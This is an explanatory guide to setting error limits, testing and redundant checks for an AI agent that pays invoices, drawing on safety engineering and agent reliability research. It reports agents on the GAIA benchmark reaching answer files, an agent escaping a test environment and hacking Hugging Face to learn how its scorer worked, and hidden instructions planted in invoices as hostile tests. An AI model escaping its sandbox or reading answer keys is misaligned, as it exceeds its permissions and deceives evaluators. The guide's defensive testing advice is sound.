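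*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) combines several measures of reliability into one score but treats safety separately, as a hard constraint, because averaging would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Even the paper's separate safety score averages to some extent. It multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, counting a minor one as 0.25 and a grave one as 1, and subtracts the result from 1. An agent with grave violations in 1% of its tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as one with minor violations in 4%. A company that wants to exclude a particular disaster has to set a limit for that specific disaster.

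For the payment agent, the board might decide that no single cause of error may lose the company more than €200,000, a sum it can lose and still pay wages. At €2,000 per payment, that is 100 payments, or half a day's work. So either someone must be able to detect a repeated error within half a day, or the agent must release payments in batches of at most 100, with a check between batches.

The limit has to apply to the total loss from one cause, because a cap on individual payments would not be enough. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reports that the Financial Stability Board suggested, in a draft, human approval or dual authorisation above certain transaction thresholds, along with restrictions on direct access to payment systems. A threshold of €10,000 would stop one misdirected payment of €300,000 but let through 5,000 misdirected payments of €2,400,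 because each looks ordinary.

### Appetite, tolerance and professional duty

In finance, an institution's board makes these choices in advance and describes them as risk appetite and risk tolerance. The Financial Stability Board defines risk appetite as the total level and types of risk that an institution is willing to assume to achieve its objectives, within what it can bear. Risk tolerance is the limit on a specific risk. In the example, the board's decision to accept some payment losses in return for faster processing expresses its risk appetite, while the €100,000 budget and the €200,000 limit are risk tolerances. The person configuring the agent cannot use a statement such as "we have a low appetite for AI risk" until someone turns it into figures like these.

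British financial regulators also require banks, insurers and some other firms to set impact tolerances. An impact tolerance is the maximum tolerable disruption to an important service, expressed at least as a length of time. It covers harm to customers and markets as well as to the firm. The firm must assume that the disruption will happen, however unlikely it seems, and since March 2025 it must be able to stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. A company outside finance can use the same idea for an agent that silently stops. If suppliers may wait at most two extra working days, the alarm for too little activity must go off early enough for staff to pay about 400 invoices by hand within that time.

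No court or professional body has published an acceptable rate of false citations in lawyers' work. In the US federal courts, a lawyer who presents a filing certifies under Rule 11 that its legal arguments have a proper basis, as far as the lawyer can tell after a reasonable inquiry. This duty concerns the care taken over a particular client's filing, so an honest mistake after proper checking may go unpunished, but a firm whose agent invents one citation in 1,000 can't excuse a failure to check by saying it met its target. The firm can still use an error rate internally to choose between tools or to decide how many people must check a draft.

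### Numerical targets in safety engineering

Engineers who design protection against physical accidents have used numerical reliability targets for decades. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level is a range of required reliability for a safety function, such as an automatic shutdown.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for functions needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or constant use |
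|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

To choose a level, engineers estimate how often an accident would happen without the safety function and compare this with the frequency they can tolerate. If a tank would overflow and injure someone once in ten years, and the operator can tolerate one such injury in 5,000 years, the function must reduce the risk by a factor of 500, which is SIL 2. The same method applies to the payment agent's checks, which have to reduce errors from 1 in 50 to 1 in 1,000, a factor of 20. But it would be wrong to call the checks "SIL 1", because the agent makes 1,000 errors a year, so the middle column doesn't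 apply, and because a safety function must also be developed and maintained as the standard prescribes.

Safety engineers also limit how much reliability anyone may claim. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets such limits in its guidance on control systems at major hazard sites. The guidance is old enough to describe parts of IEC 61508 as drafts, but its figures are still useful. For an ordinary control system, designers may claim no better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If safety depends on an operator taking the correct action, they should typically assume that the operator fails 1 time in 10. At best they may assume 1 time in 100, and only after exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training.

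A clerk who missed 1 error in 10 would let through 100 of the agent's 1,000 wrong payments, twice the number the company can accept. The clerk would probably miss more than that, because an alarm alerts the plant operator that something is wrong, whereas the clerk has to find about 20 wrong payments in every 1,000 payments that mostly look fine.

Aviation sets a much lower rate for the worst outcomes. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. When regulators derived this figure, serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from failures of the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one such accident per 10 million hours, assumed that an aircraft has about 100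 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance among them. The rules for large passenger aircraft also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. The payment agent should likewise have both a rate and a separate limit on single events.

British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", even if they have already met a target. Engineers call this level of risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under a Court of Appeal judgment from 1949, an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. If a guard costs €150,000 and would prevent injuries valued at €100,000, it would fail a simple cost-benefit test. A British employer would probably still have to fit it, although the courts have never set a ratio for what counts as grossly disproportionate.

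ALARP applies between an upper and a lower limit on risk. British guidance treats a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 as the most that workers should face, and 1 in 10,000 as the most that others should impose on members of the public. Regulators generally regard a yearly risk below about 1 in a million as acceptable. One way to deal with people who gain nothing from an activity is to give them a stricter limit, as this guidance does for the public, instead of averaging their risk with other people's.

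### The dispute over numbers for AI agents

People disagree about whether such numbers make sense for AI. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that engineers measure random failures in hardware, but meet a SIL in software by using development techniques that are more rigorous at higher levels. A SIL 3 label on software therefore describes how it was built, not its measured failure rate. Much of that rigour comes from specifying and reviewing what the program does, which is harder for a language model because nobody writes its behaviour line by line.

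*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that many quantitative methods from safety engineering will probably work poorly for AI systems that are uncertain and can behave differently from one run to the next. It also notes long-standing reservations about SILs within engineering. It still considers SIL equivalents for the most advanced AI a promising subject for research, and suggests that the levels AI developers already use, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, may be analogous. The analogy is loose, because a SIL specifies how reliably a protection must work, whereas a developer's level mostly depends on what the model could do if misused.

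*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers mostly use capability as a proxy for risk instead of expressing risk as the likelihood and severity of harm, and identifies this as a general weakness of the field. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer's framework 0% for both fully and partly quantified risk tolerance. A company that buys a model from such a developer has no numerical tolerance to adopt, so it has to set one for its own task.

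A number can also be too vague to help. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which an organisation accepts a system because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below the approved threshold of 0.25. Neither figure has a unit, so a reader can't tell how many people would be harmed or how. The example also leaves out the margin of error around 0.18, which could extend above the threshold. A limit such as "at most 50 wrong payments a year" has a clear unit, and the company can count the payments.

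The sceptics are right about rare disasters. Nobody can show by observation that an AI agent causes a catastrophe less than once in a billion hours, and nobody can calculate the rate from the agent's parts, because it has no separate parts with known failure rates. Their case is much weaker for frequent errors, since 50,000 payments a year produce plenty of evidence. The company should set a numerical limit on the rate of errors it can count. It should limit the damage from a ruinous event by design, because a bank that refuses to release more than one lot at a time protects the company even if everyone has misjudged the agent.

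### Comparing the agent with people

Many managers would skip the loss budget and ask only that the agent be as good as the people it replaces. This test has merit. Suppose the clerks pay 150 invoices wrongly each year and the agent, with its checks, would pay 60 wrongly. A company that rejects the agent for exceeding its limit of 50 keeps the 150 errors. The comparison also reveals limits that nobody applied before the agent. Either the company can accept 150 errors and the limit is too strict, or the present process has needed repair for years.

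To use this benchmark, the company has to measure its whole present process, including the supervisor who checks the payment list and the bank that rejects mismatched accounts, because an agent that does better than a clerk working alone can still do worse than the whole process. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* criticises AI developers for inconsistent use of marginal risk, the risk a system adds to a baseline. A company can make the same mistake by choosing an unusually bad month for its clerks as the baseline.

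A company can check statistically whether an agent is "as good as" the baseline with a non-inferiority test, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* lists among the methods for comparing a system's safety with a baseline. The company decides beforehand how much worse the agent may be, say 0.1 percentage points, and then tests whether it can rule out a larger gap. The baseline must stay fixed, because if each new version only has to come within 0.1 points of the previous one, five updates could each pass and together make the process 0.5 points worse.

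An agent that performs as well as people on average can still be riskier, because its errors are more likely to cluster. This is a good reason to require the agent to be better than people, with a margin to cover failures that the comparison didn't include. The size of the margin is a matter of judgement, but it should be larger where outsiders bear the harm. No margin on average performance is enough if the company can't quantify the clustered failures.

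For recoverable errors, the company may start using the agent once it meets the human benchmark, but should keep improving the process until losses are within the loss budget. In the example, the company would introduce the agent at 60 errors and continue working towards 50. For ruinous or irreversible events, the absolute limit should apply to people as well as agents, so a clerk who could lose €10 million with one keystroke would also need a safeguard.

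### Refusing to delegate

Sometimes a task should not be automated at all. The Financial Stability Board's draft suggests that boards could name prohibited uses, and gives "fully automated decision-making in critical business areas" as an example. Taken literally, this might rule out the payment agent's starting design. A board that adopts such a rule has to define "critical". It can use the tiers to do this for each action, which is better than banning a whole department from using agents.

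Refusing to delegate a task to an AI agent makes most sense if a mistake would be ruinous or irreversible and nobody can cap the damage. It is also justified if no affordable set of checks can reach the tolerable error rate. Other decisions require a person who can answer for them. Someone facing a prison sentence is owed reasons by a judge with the authority to decide otherwise, even if an agent would make fewer errors.

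In a report on losing control of AI systems, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommend establishing whether a deployment is high-stakes and then asking whether the system needs each action available to it to do its task. They are concerned with threats to whole societies, but the test also applies to the payment agent. The agent would fail this test if it could change suppliers' bank details, because it doesn't need to do that to pay invoices.

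Refusal also makes financial sense in this case. If each of the 500 yearly changes takes a clerk ten minutes at €40 an hour, letting the agent make them saves about €3,300 a year. One additional fraud of €300,000 every 90 years would cancel that saving. Clerks fall for forged letters too, so the comparison depends on how many more or fewer frauds the agent would let through. If the agent is better at spotting forgeries, the company can use it to warn the clerk without letting it edit.

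The risks of refusing to use an AI agent are easy to overlook because incident reports don't record them. The Financial Stability Board's final report, as quoted by PYMNTS, lists reduced competitiveness and a weaker ability to detect and manage cyber threats among the risks of not adopting AI. A hospital that bans an agent from checking prescriptions may miss dangerous drug combinations that the agent would have found. A refusal should therefore come with a reason and a review date. Under the Board's draft, directors would receive information that lets them reassess earlier decisions not to use AI, as well as decisions to use it.

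### Who decides and who signs

The board should set the loss budget, the limit for a single event and the list of prohibited uses, because these commit the whole company. The people who build the agent know most about its errors, but they shouldn't decide how many are acceptable, and neither should a manager whose bonus depends on the savings. In countries where the board only supervises, senior management may have to make these decisions under the board's oversight. The head of the process then turns the budget into an acceptable error rate for each action, and someone independent of the project challenges the assumptions. The Financial Stability Board describes a similar division of responsibility in banks, where business units assess their own uses, a separate risk function reviews them and auditors check both.

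People outside the company bear part of the risk but have no part in deciding how much is acceptable. Before setting a limit on payment delays, the company can ask a few small suppliers how long they could wait for their money. Where an agent plans physical work, the workers exposed to the danger should have a say before the company sets the level of risk, and in many countries the law already requires employers to consult them on safety.

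One named person should sign for the residual risk. That person should control the budget for checks and be able to stop the agent without asking permission. For payments this is usually the finance director, and for a court filing it is the lawyer responsible for the case. The AI provider can't take this role, since it knows neither the company's cash reserves nor its suppliers. The signed page should state the tolerable rate, the assumed loss per error, the limit for one event, the agent's permissions and the point at which the agent must stop. The signature should lapse after a year, or earlier if one of the events that require a new assessment occurs, so that a new finance director doesn't inherit a risk that nobody has explained to her.

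## Testing whether the agent meets the required level

Vendors usually quote an average success rate, which doesn't show whether an agent's failures follow a pattern. Suppose two agents each get 90% of invoices right. The first always gets credit notes wrong but handles everything else correctly, so the company can give credit notes to a clerk and leave the rest to the agent. The second fails on one invoice in ten, with no pattern that anyone can find.

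### What average success hides

Rabanser and colleagues measure four things that an average leaves out. Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with changed conditions, and predictability is whether its stated confidence shows when it will fail. Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm follows. The first version of the study, from February 2026, covered 14 models, according to AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*. The final version covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

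The models worked on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds, so it is closer than GAIA to paying invoices. Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

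In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. Overall reliability, the average of the first three dimensions, ranges from 0.69 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the most accurate agent ranks third in reliability. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. It is hard to judge how small those gains are because the two scales measure different things. An agent can also score well on consistency by failing consistently. The least accurate agent in the table has more consistent outcomes than ten of the other fourteen.

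The detailed results are more useful to the payment company than the ranking. When the researchers paraphrased the instructions, agents kept between 76% and 96% of their accuracy, so a harmless-looking edit to a prompt can substantially reduce accuracy. The agents' stated confidence was a poor predictor of failure. When a success was compared with a failure, the best agent had reported more confidence in the success 75% of the time and the worst agent 54% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. A rule that the payment agent must ask for help when it is unsure would therefore miss many errors. On the airline tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

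### Succeeding every time

If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs and the runs are independent, its chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9 to the power of 8, or about 43%. Researchers write pass^k for the chance that all of k attempts succeed, and pass@k for the chance that at least one does. The same agent's pass@8 is almost 100%. Pass@k is a useful measure for a programmer who can ask for eight drafts and keep one that works. The payment agent has to pay each invoice correctly the first time, so the company should ask vendors for pass^k.

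Repeated runs also distinguish the two agents described above. If each invoice is run eight times, the agent that fails only on credit notes will succeed every time on 90% of invoices, because its runs on the same invoice always end the same way. The other agent will succeed every time on only 43%.

Rabanser and colleagues turn this into a consistency score for each task, (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, and Princeton University has since corrected it. The corrected score describes only the runs that took place. With five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average, not 0. With 20 runs it would score about 0.05, so a company that uses the measure should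 run its important cases more than five times.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a non-profit organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, sorts tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In November 2025, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to over 20, and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. METR has since revised its figures, but the time horizon still depends heavily on the success rate chosen, and headlines usually report the 50% figure.

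Neither figure is close to what a payment agent needs. METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to a success rate of 99.9% gives a horizon of about a tenth of a second, which can't be right, because the model does longer tasks very reliably. The curve describes the middle of the range of success rates and can't support claims about rare failures.

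Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026), in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, summarise several of METR's warnings about its time-horizon measure. The tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and models do worse on less structured work. A four-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for four hours, or that an organisation can delegate every shorter task. METR added in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours, a level the strongest models had already reached, are unreliable with its current tasks. Time horizons are good evidence of how fast AI is improving, but they can't replace a test on the company's own invoices.

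### How many clean trials are enough

The company has to measure two things. The first is the agent's own error rate, which determines what share of errors the checks around it must catch. If the agent makes 20 errors in 1,000 test invoices, its true error rate is probably between 1.2% and 3.1%. To reach the limit of 1 in 1,000, the checks must then catch between 92% and 97% of errors. A test of this size is affordable and gives a useful estimate.

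The second is the rate of errors that take effect after all the checks, where the company hopes to see none. Suppose each payment has the same chance p of going wrong, independently of the others. The chance of n payments without an error is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% confidence bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 payments without an error, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 100. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 such payments, which takes 15 working days at 200 invoices a day.

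The test can still support the same claim if a payment goes wrong, but it has to be longer, with about 4,750 payments for one failure and 6,300 for two. The company has to set the length and the permitted number of failures before the test starts, so that nobody can keep extending it until the result looks good.

A process that only just meets the limit will nearly always fail this test, which requires 3,000 payments without an error. A process with half the permitted error rate has only a 22% chance of passing. A test of 10,000 payments that allows up to four errors gives the same standard of proof and raises that chance to 44%. A process with a tenth of the permitted error rate passes the shorter test 74% of the time and the longer one almost always. The company should therefore aim for an error rate well below its limit or plan for a long test.

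Testing rare actions in normal use can take decades. The limit for fraudulent changes of bank details was 1 in 5,000 changes, and showing that the agent meets it would take 15,000 changes without a fraud, or 30 years at 500 changes a year. The company can instead test the agent on forged requests. If ten of the 500 requests each year come from fraudsters, a limit of one successful fraud in ten years means that at most 1 forged request in 100 may succeed. The agent would need to catch all of 300 forged requests to support the claim that it meets this limit. The company can write 300 forgeries in a few weeks, but the result holds only if they resemble the ones that criminals will send next year.

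### Rates that no test can show

Splitting the rate doesn't help with the most severe accidents. The target in aviation is fewer than one catastrophe in a billion flight hours. To show that a system meets it, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a catastrophe. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years to log that many. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA engineers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing can establish such rates for software. They also showed that running several versions side by side doesn't solve the problem, because testing can't show that the versions fail independently.

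Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If someone starts with no particular knowledge about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure, they can give it only about an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. Littlewood and Strigini found that good development methods and experience with similar programs add some confidence, but not nearly enough to support the most extreme reliability claims.

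This limit still applies to AI agents, even though a company can run thousands of copies at once. At €0.20 per run (an illustrative price), 3 million test runs cost €600,000, which a large bank could pay to show a failure rate below 1 in a million. But the bank would also need 3 million realistic cases, and generated cases contain only the difficulties that a person or model included. The failure that ruins a company is likely to come from a situation nobody imagined. To protect itself against such failures, the company has to rely on the limits around the agent, which it can test directly.

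### Cases that flatter the agent

The 3/n rule applies only to the mix of cases in the test. Suppose that 5% of the company's invoices are in foreign currencies, the test left them out, and the agent gets a tenth of them wrong. The agent could then make no errors in the test and still make 250 a year, five times the limit. Testers should draw cases at random from a whole year. They should also add extra cases of rare types and report those results separately.

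Similar test cases also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If 3,000 test invoices come from 60 suppliers with 50 each, an agent that can read one invoice from a supplier can probably read the other 49. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation within it. With a correlation of 0.2, the 3,000 invoices are equivalent to about 280 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. The company can't estimate the correlation from a test with no errors, so it has to use the errors of earlier versions or include many more suppliers in the test.

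An agent may also find the answers to the test. Princeton University discovered that agents taking the GAIA test could reach a file containing the correct answers, and that some went straight to websites that host them. It blocked this access before publishing the final results. The payment company can easily make the same mistake if it tests the agent on last year's invoices while the agent can read the books, which show what the clerks paid.

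The answers that the agent is tested against may be wrong. In τ-bench, 24 of the original 50 airline tasks contained errors, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. If clerks paid 150 of last year's 50,000 invoices wrongly, their record has an error rate of 0.3%, three times the limit being tested. Someone has to examine every disagreement between the agent and the record, ideally without knowing which answer came from the agent. Errors that the agent and the clerks both made won't show up as disagreements, so a sample of the agreements is worth checking too.

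Repeated attempts also make a pass weaker evidence. A process exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each test, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tests on fresh cases. If the builders fix the agent and retest it on the same cases each time, a pass is even weaker evidence. The test report should list every attempt, including the failures.

### Counting failures or weighing them

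A success rate counts all failures equally, even when some cost far more than others. Suppose one agent pays 500 of 50,000 invoices late, at a cost of €20 each, while another handling the same number sends 100 payments of €2,000 to the wrong account. The second agent has a higher success rate, 99.8% against 99%, but loses €200,000 rather than €10,000. A comparison of the two should therefore weight failures by their cost.

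Weighting violations by severity has its own problems. Rabanser and colleagues count a grave violation as only four times as bad as a minor one, whereas in the payment example a fraudulent account change costs 750 times as much as an invoice underpaid by €400. Their harm score, where higher is better, is also an average over only the tasks with violations. An agent with eight minor violations and two grave ones scores 0.6. If its builders eliminate all eight minor violations, the score falls to 0, even though the agent has improved. The study also reports how often violations occur, which shows the improvement, but a company that used the harm score alone would miss it.

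Someone must also judge how severe each error is. In the study, the language model GPT-4o did this using records of each run, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that this method has its own reliability problems. A weighted total also depends heavily on a few grave errors that may never appear in a test of 3,000 cases. Unweighted error counts are less informative about harm but much easier to verify.

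The payment company should use both measures. An agent passes only if its failures in each severity class stay within the limit for that class. The company can then use the weighted total, in euros, to help choose between agents that have passed. An action beyond the agent's authority counts as a failure even if it did no harm.

### From past cases to full release

The first tests use past cases, because mistakes there do no harm. The agent works on copies of last year's invoices, with a dummy bank in place of the real one. This stage gives the first estimate of the error rate and quickly eliminates weak candidates.

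Testers then try hard and hostile cases, most of which come from the list of possible failures for each action drawn up during the impact assessment. The hard cases include smudged scans, duplicate invoices, an expired password and a bank connection that breaks just after the agent has sent a payment. For the hostile cases, testers hide instructions in invoices and forge requests to change account details. The published reliability scores don't cover these because Rabanser and colleagues excluded deliberate attacks. Each case should run many times, since an attacker who keeps trying will probably soon get past an agent that resists a hidden instruction nine times in ten. Testers should leave the results out of the average error rate because these cases are much harder than normal work.

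An agent under test should have no working credentials for live systems and no access to the program that scores its answers. In July 2026, according to CNA, an OpenAI agent escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that the agent seemed to have done this mainly to work out how the evaluation's scorer operated.

In the third stage, the agent runs beside the existing process without affecting it, which engineers call shadow running. It receives each day's invoices and prepares payments that are never sent, while clerks pay the invoices as usual. Each evening the company compares the agent's payments with the clerks' and checks them against an independent list of debts to find any that are missing. Fifteen days would provide 3,000 invoices, but a three-month run also covers several month-ends and a tax deadline. Because no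 supplier answers the agent's emails and no bank rejects its payments, shadow running can't reveal errors in how the agent handles those responses.

A limited release fills this gap by having the agent make real payments. The agent might pay 20 invoices a day, with a cap on the daily total that the company could afford to lose. It is better to choose suppliers at random and rely on the cap to limit losses. Many companies would start with small invoices from familiar suppliers, but those are the easiest cases, so success with them is weak evidence of how the agent will handle the rest. Before the release starts, the company should write down the conditions for moving to the next stage and for stopping. Rabanser and colleagues similarly suggest requiring minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its trial environment.

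The company should still move to full release in steps, perhaps doubling the volume every week. The clerks' process has to stay usable during this time, because a company that has dismissed its clerks can't return to that process if the agent performs worse than expected. The company can move faster if errors are recoverable and the agent already does better than the clerks.

### Who tests and how much

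The people who build an agent should test it constantly, but their tests can't be the final evidence, because they know which cases it handles well and they want to finish. Someone else should choose the final cases, keep them secret and decide what counts as an error. That person shouldn't report to the builders or to a manager who gains from the release. US bank supervisors similarly asked, in their 2011 guidance on models, for validation to have a degree of independence from development and use. In a small company, the tester can be an accountant from another department or an outside firm.

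An AI model can mark thousands of test results, but it can't replace an independent person, because similar models tend to fail on the same inputs. The tester should mark a random sample by hand and compare those marks with the model's.

The Financial Stability Board's final guidance proposes testing and continuous monitoring in proportion to materiality and risk, according to *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a report from the Greek technology outlet InfoCom. A company still has to decide what is proportionate, and the table gives one example.

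| Tier | Evidence before full release | Who must be independent |
|---|---|---|
| Low | About 50 past cases and a check of permissions | A colleague reviews the builders' tests |
| Medium | About 1,000 past cases, hard cases with repeated runs, two weeks of shadow running | Someone outside the project chooses and marks the final cases |
| High | Enough cases to support the tolerable rate at 95% confidence, hostile tests by specialists, shadow running over several month-ends, a limited release | Testers report to neither the builders nor the head of the process |

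If a high-tier action happens too rarely to provide the required number of test cases, the company has to test the parts of the action separately, as with the forged requests, and limit the possible damage by design. If it can do neither, the agent shouldn't perform the action.

### Monitoring after release

Testing before release estimates an error rate, and monitoring shows whether it still holds. Suppose a clerk checks 20 of each day's 200 payments, chosen at random. If a fault affects every payment, the clerk finds it on the first day. If it affects a tenth of them, the chance of finding it that day is about 89%, and if it affects one in a hundred, the chance is about 19%. Random checks therefore find widespread faults quickly, but they are slow to show that the error rate has doubled from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, because the clerk would see about five errors a year at the lower rate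 and ten at the higher.

Automatic comparisons cover every payment at little cost. If the agent starts leaving out tax, the ratio of the amount paid to the amount on the order falls by a sixth for one supplier after another, and a simple program can detect this within an hour. Other useful signals are the number of payments per hour, the share the bank rejects, the number of invoices set aside, and any use of a tool the task doesn't need. Each signal needs a threshold and a person who responds to it. Complaints from suppliers should go into the same record, since they reveal errors that every internal check missed.

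The company can also test the agent on the same set of old cases every morning, before it processes new invoices. A sudden change in the results suggests that the provider has altered the model, even if the provider hasn't announced a change. Because the cases never change, good results on them don't show how well the agent handles new kinds of invoice.

### When old evidence no longer counts

Salman and colleagues point out that a test result applies to a particular combination of model, prompt, tools, permissions, settings and resource limits. They saw the need to record these details when they compared two agent systems, OpenClaw and NanoBot. Outcome labels differed between their main benchmark and a more detailed set of runs, and the main benchmark had not kept full details of versions and settings. The payment company should store these details with every result, or it won't know which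 evidence a change has invalidated.

| Change | What the old tests no longer show | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Any measured error rate | Past, hard and hostile cases, then a shadow run |
| New wording in the prompt | Any measured error rate | Past, hard and hostile cases |
| New tool or permission | What the agent can damage, and how attackers can use it | The impact assessment, then all stages for the new actions and hostile cases for the old ones |
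| New type of case | Nothing about the new type | Shadow running and a limited release for that type |

The count of clean payments should start again at zero after a change of model, because a version that lowers the average error rate can still introduce a rare fault that the old one never had. Princeton University found that the newest models were clearly more accurate than their predecessors, yet on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable. Earlier evidence is still of some use for estimating the average error rate, since a new model usually resembles the old one and is often better, and a comparison of both versions on the same cases will quickly show a large difference.

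This makes frequent updates a burden, mainly because of the staff time they take. Replaying 3,000 invoices costs €600 in computing at the price assumed earlier, but examining the disagreements may occupy an accountant for a week. The company can save much of this work by fixing the model version in its contract and grouping changes into two or three releases a year. Security fixes can't wait for the next release, so when one is needed, the agent can go back to the limited release, with its cap of 20 invoices a day, until the new version has passed its tests.

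## Adding redundant checks and ways to recover

The payment agent has an error rate of 2% and a limit of 1 in 1,000, so its checks must catch 95% of its errors. One check that catches 90% is not enough, so the company needs a second, redundant check. How much the second check adds depends mostly on whether it fails on the same payments as the first.

### What each option catches

| Option | What it catches or limits | What gets past it |
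|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules outside the model | Wrong amounts, duplicates, forbidden actions | Anything the rules don't describe |
| Reconciliation against records | Missing and duplicate payments | Errors already in the records |
| A second model | Misread invoices, odd requests | Mistakes that both models make |
| Voting among several runs | Random slips | Misunderstandings that every run repeats |
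| An independent data source | Forged account details, corrupted files | Facts the source doesn't cover |
| Spending and volume caps | Damage from repeated errors | Small, scattered errors |
| Delayed execution | Errors that a slower check finds in time | Errors nobody looks for during the delay |
| Rollback | Bad changes to the company's own data | Payments already sent |
| Practised manual fallback | Stoppages | Errors made while the agent is running |

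Fixed rules are the first check to add, because they are cheap and anyone can read what they cover. A short program between the agent and the bank can refuse a payment unless the amount matches the order and the invoice number is new for that supplier. In the starting design, the agent makes these comparisons itself, so one fault can affect both the payment and the check on it. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) gives the example of a robot that takes its plans from the language model GPT-4. A separate program approves a plan only if it obeys the rules of the task and reaches the goal, so the robot never carries out an invalid plan. Such programs enforce only the requirements that somebody has written down. If a purchasing clerk typed the wrong price into the order, a payment for that amount will still pass the check.

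Comparing payments with the list of debts reveals invoices that the agent never paid, as long as the agent can't edit the list. An independent data source can also catch errors in the company's own records. For example, a supplier's monthly statement shows an unpaid invoice even if the company's books wrongly record it as settled.

A second model can judge things that are hard to write as a rule, such as whether the goods on an invoice are what the company usually buys from that supplier. The company should decide in advance which requirements a program will check and which a model will check. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) found that language models are poor at deciding this themselves. They tended to claim too much, and they made mistakes together when the answer wasn't obvious. A language model supplied the study's reference answers for the regulatory texts, so the direction of the result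 is more reliable than its size, although a comparison with 53 human labels supported it.

### Two checks that each miss 10%

A check's miss rate is the share of wrong actions it lets through. Suppose the company has two checks and each misses 10%. If they fail independently, the second check misses a tenth of what the first let through, so together they miss 1%.

They are not independent if one cause can defeat both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If both checks look up account numbers in the same supplier file, a single forged entry gets past both. Engineers in the nuclear industry introduced a simple way to calculate the effect in the 1970s, the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β (beta) of each check's misses comes from causes that defeat both checks, and that the remaining misses occur independently. If each check misses a share p of the errors, then:

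Joint miss rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers the common causes. The second is the chance that both checks miss the same error for unrelated reasons. With p at 10% and β at 20%, the result is 2% + (8%)², or about 2.6%. With β at 60%, it is 6% + (4%)², or about 6.2%. The table applies this to the agent's 1,000 wrong payments a year.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Joint miss rate | Wrong payments a year | Within the limit of 50? |
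|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10 | Yes |
| 20% | 2.6% | 26 | Yes |
| 60% | 6.2% | 62 | No |

The limit allows both checks to miss the same 5% of errors, a rate they reach when about 47% of their misses share a cause. Above that share, adding a third check of the same kind does little. If the common causes also defeat it, the joint miss rate only falls from 6.16% to 6.01%, which prevents about 1.5 wrong payments a year. At €1 per payment, the company would spend more than €30,000 for each error stopped. A rule with different weaknesses would help far more, even if it caught only half of the errors, since it would cut the wrong payments from 62 to 31.

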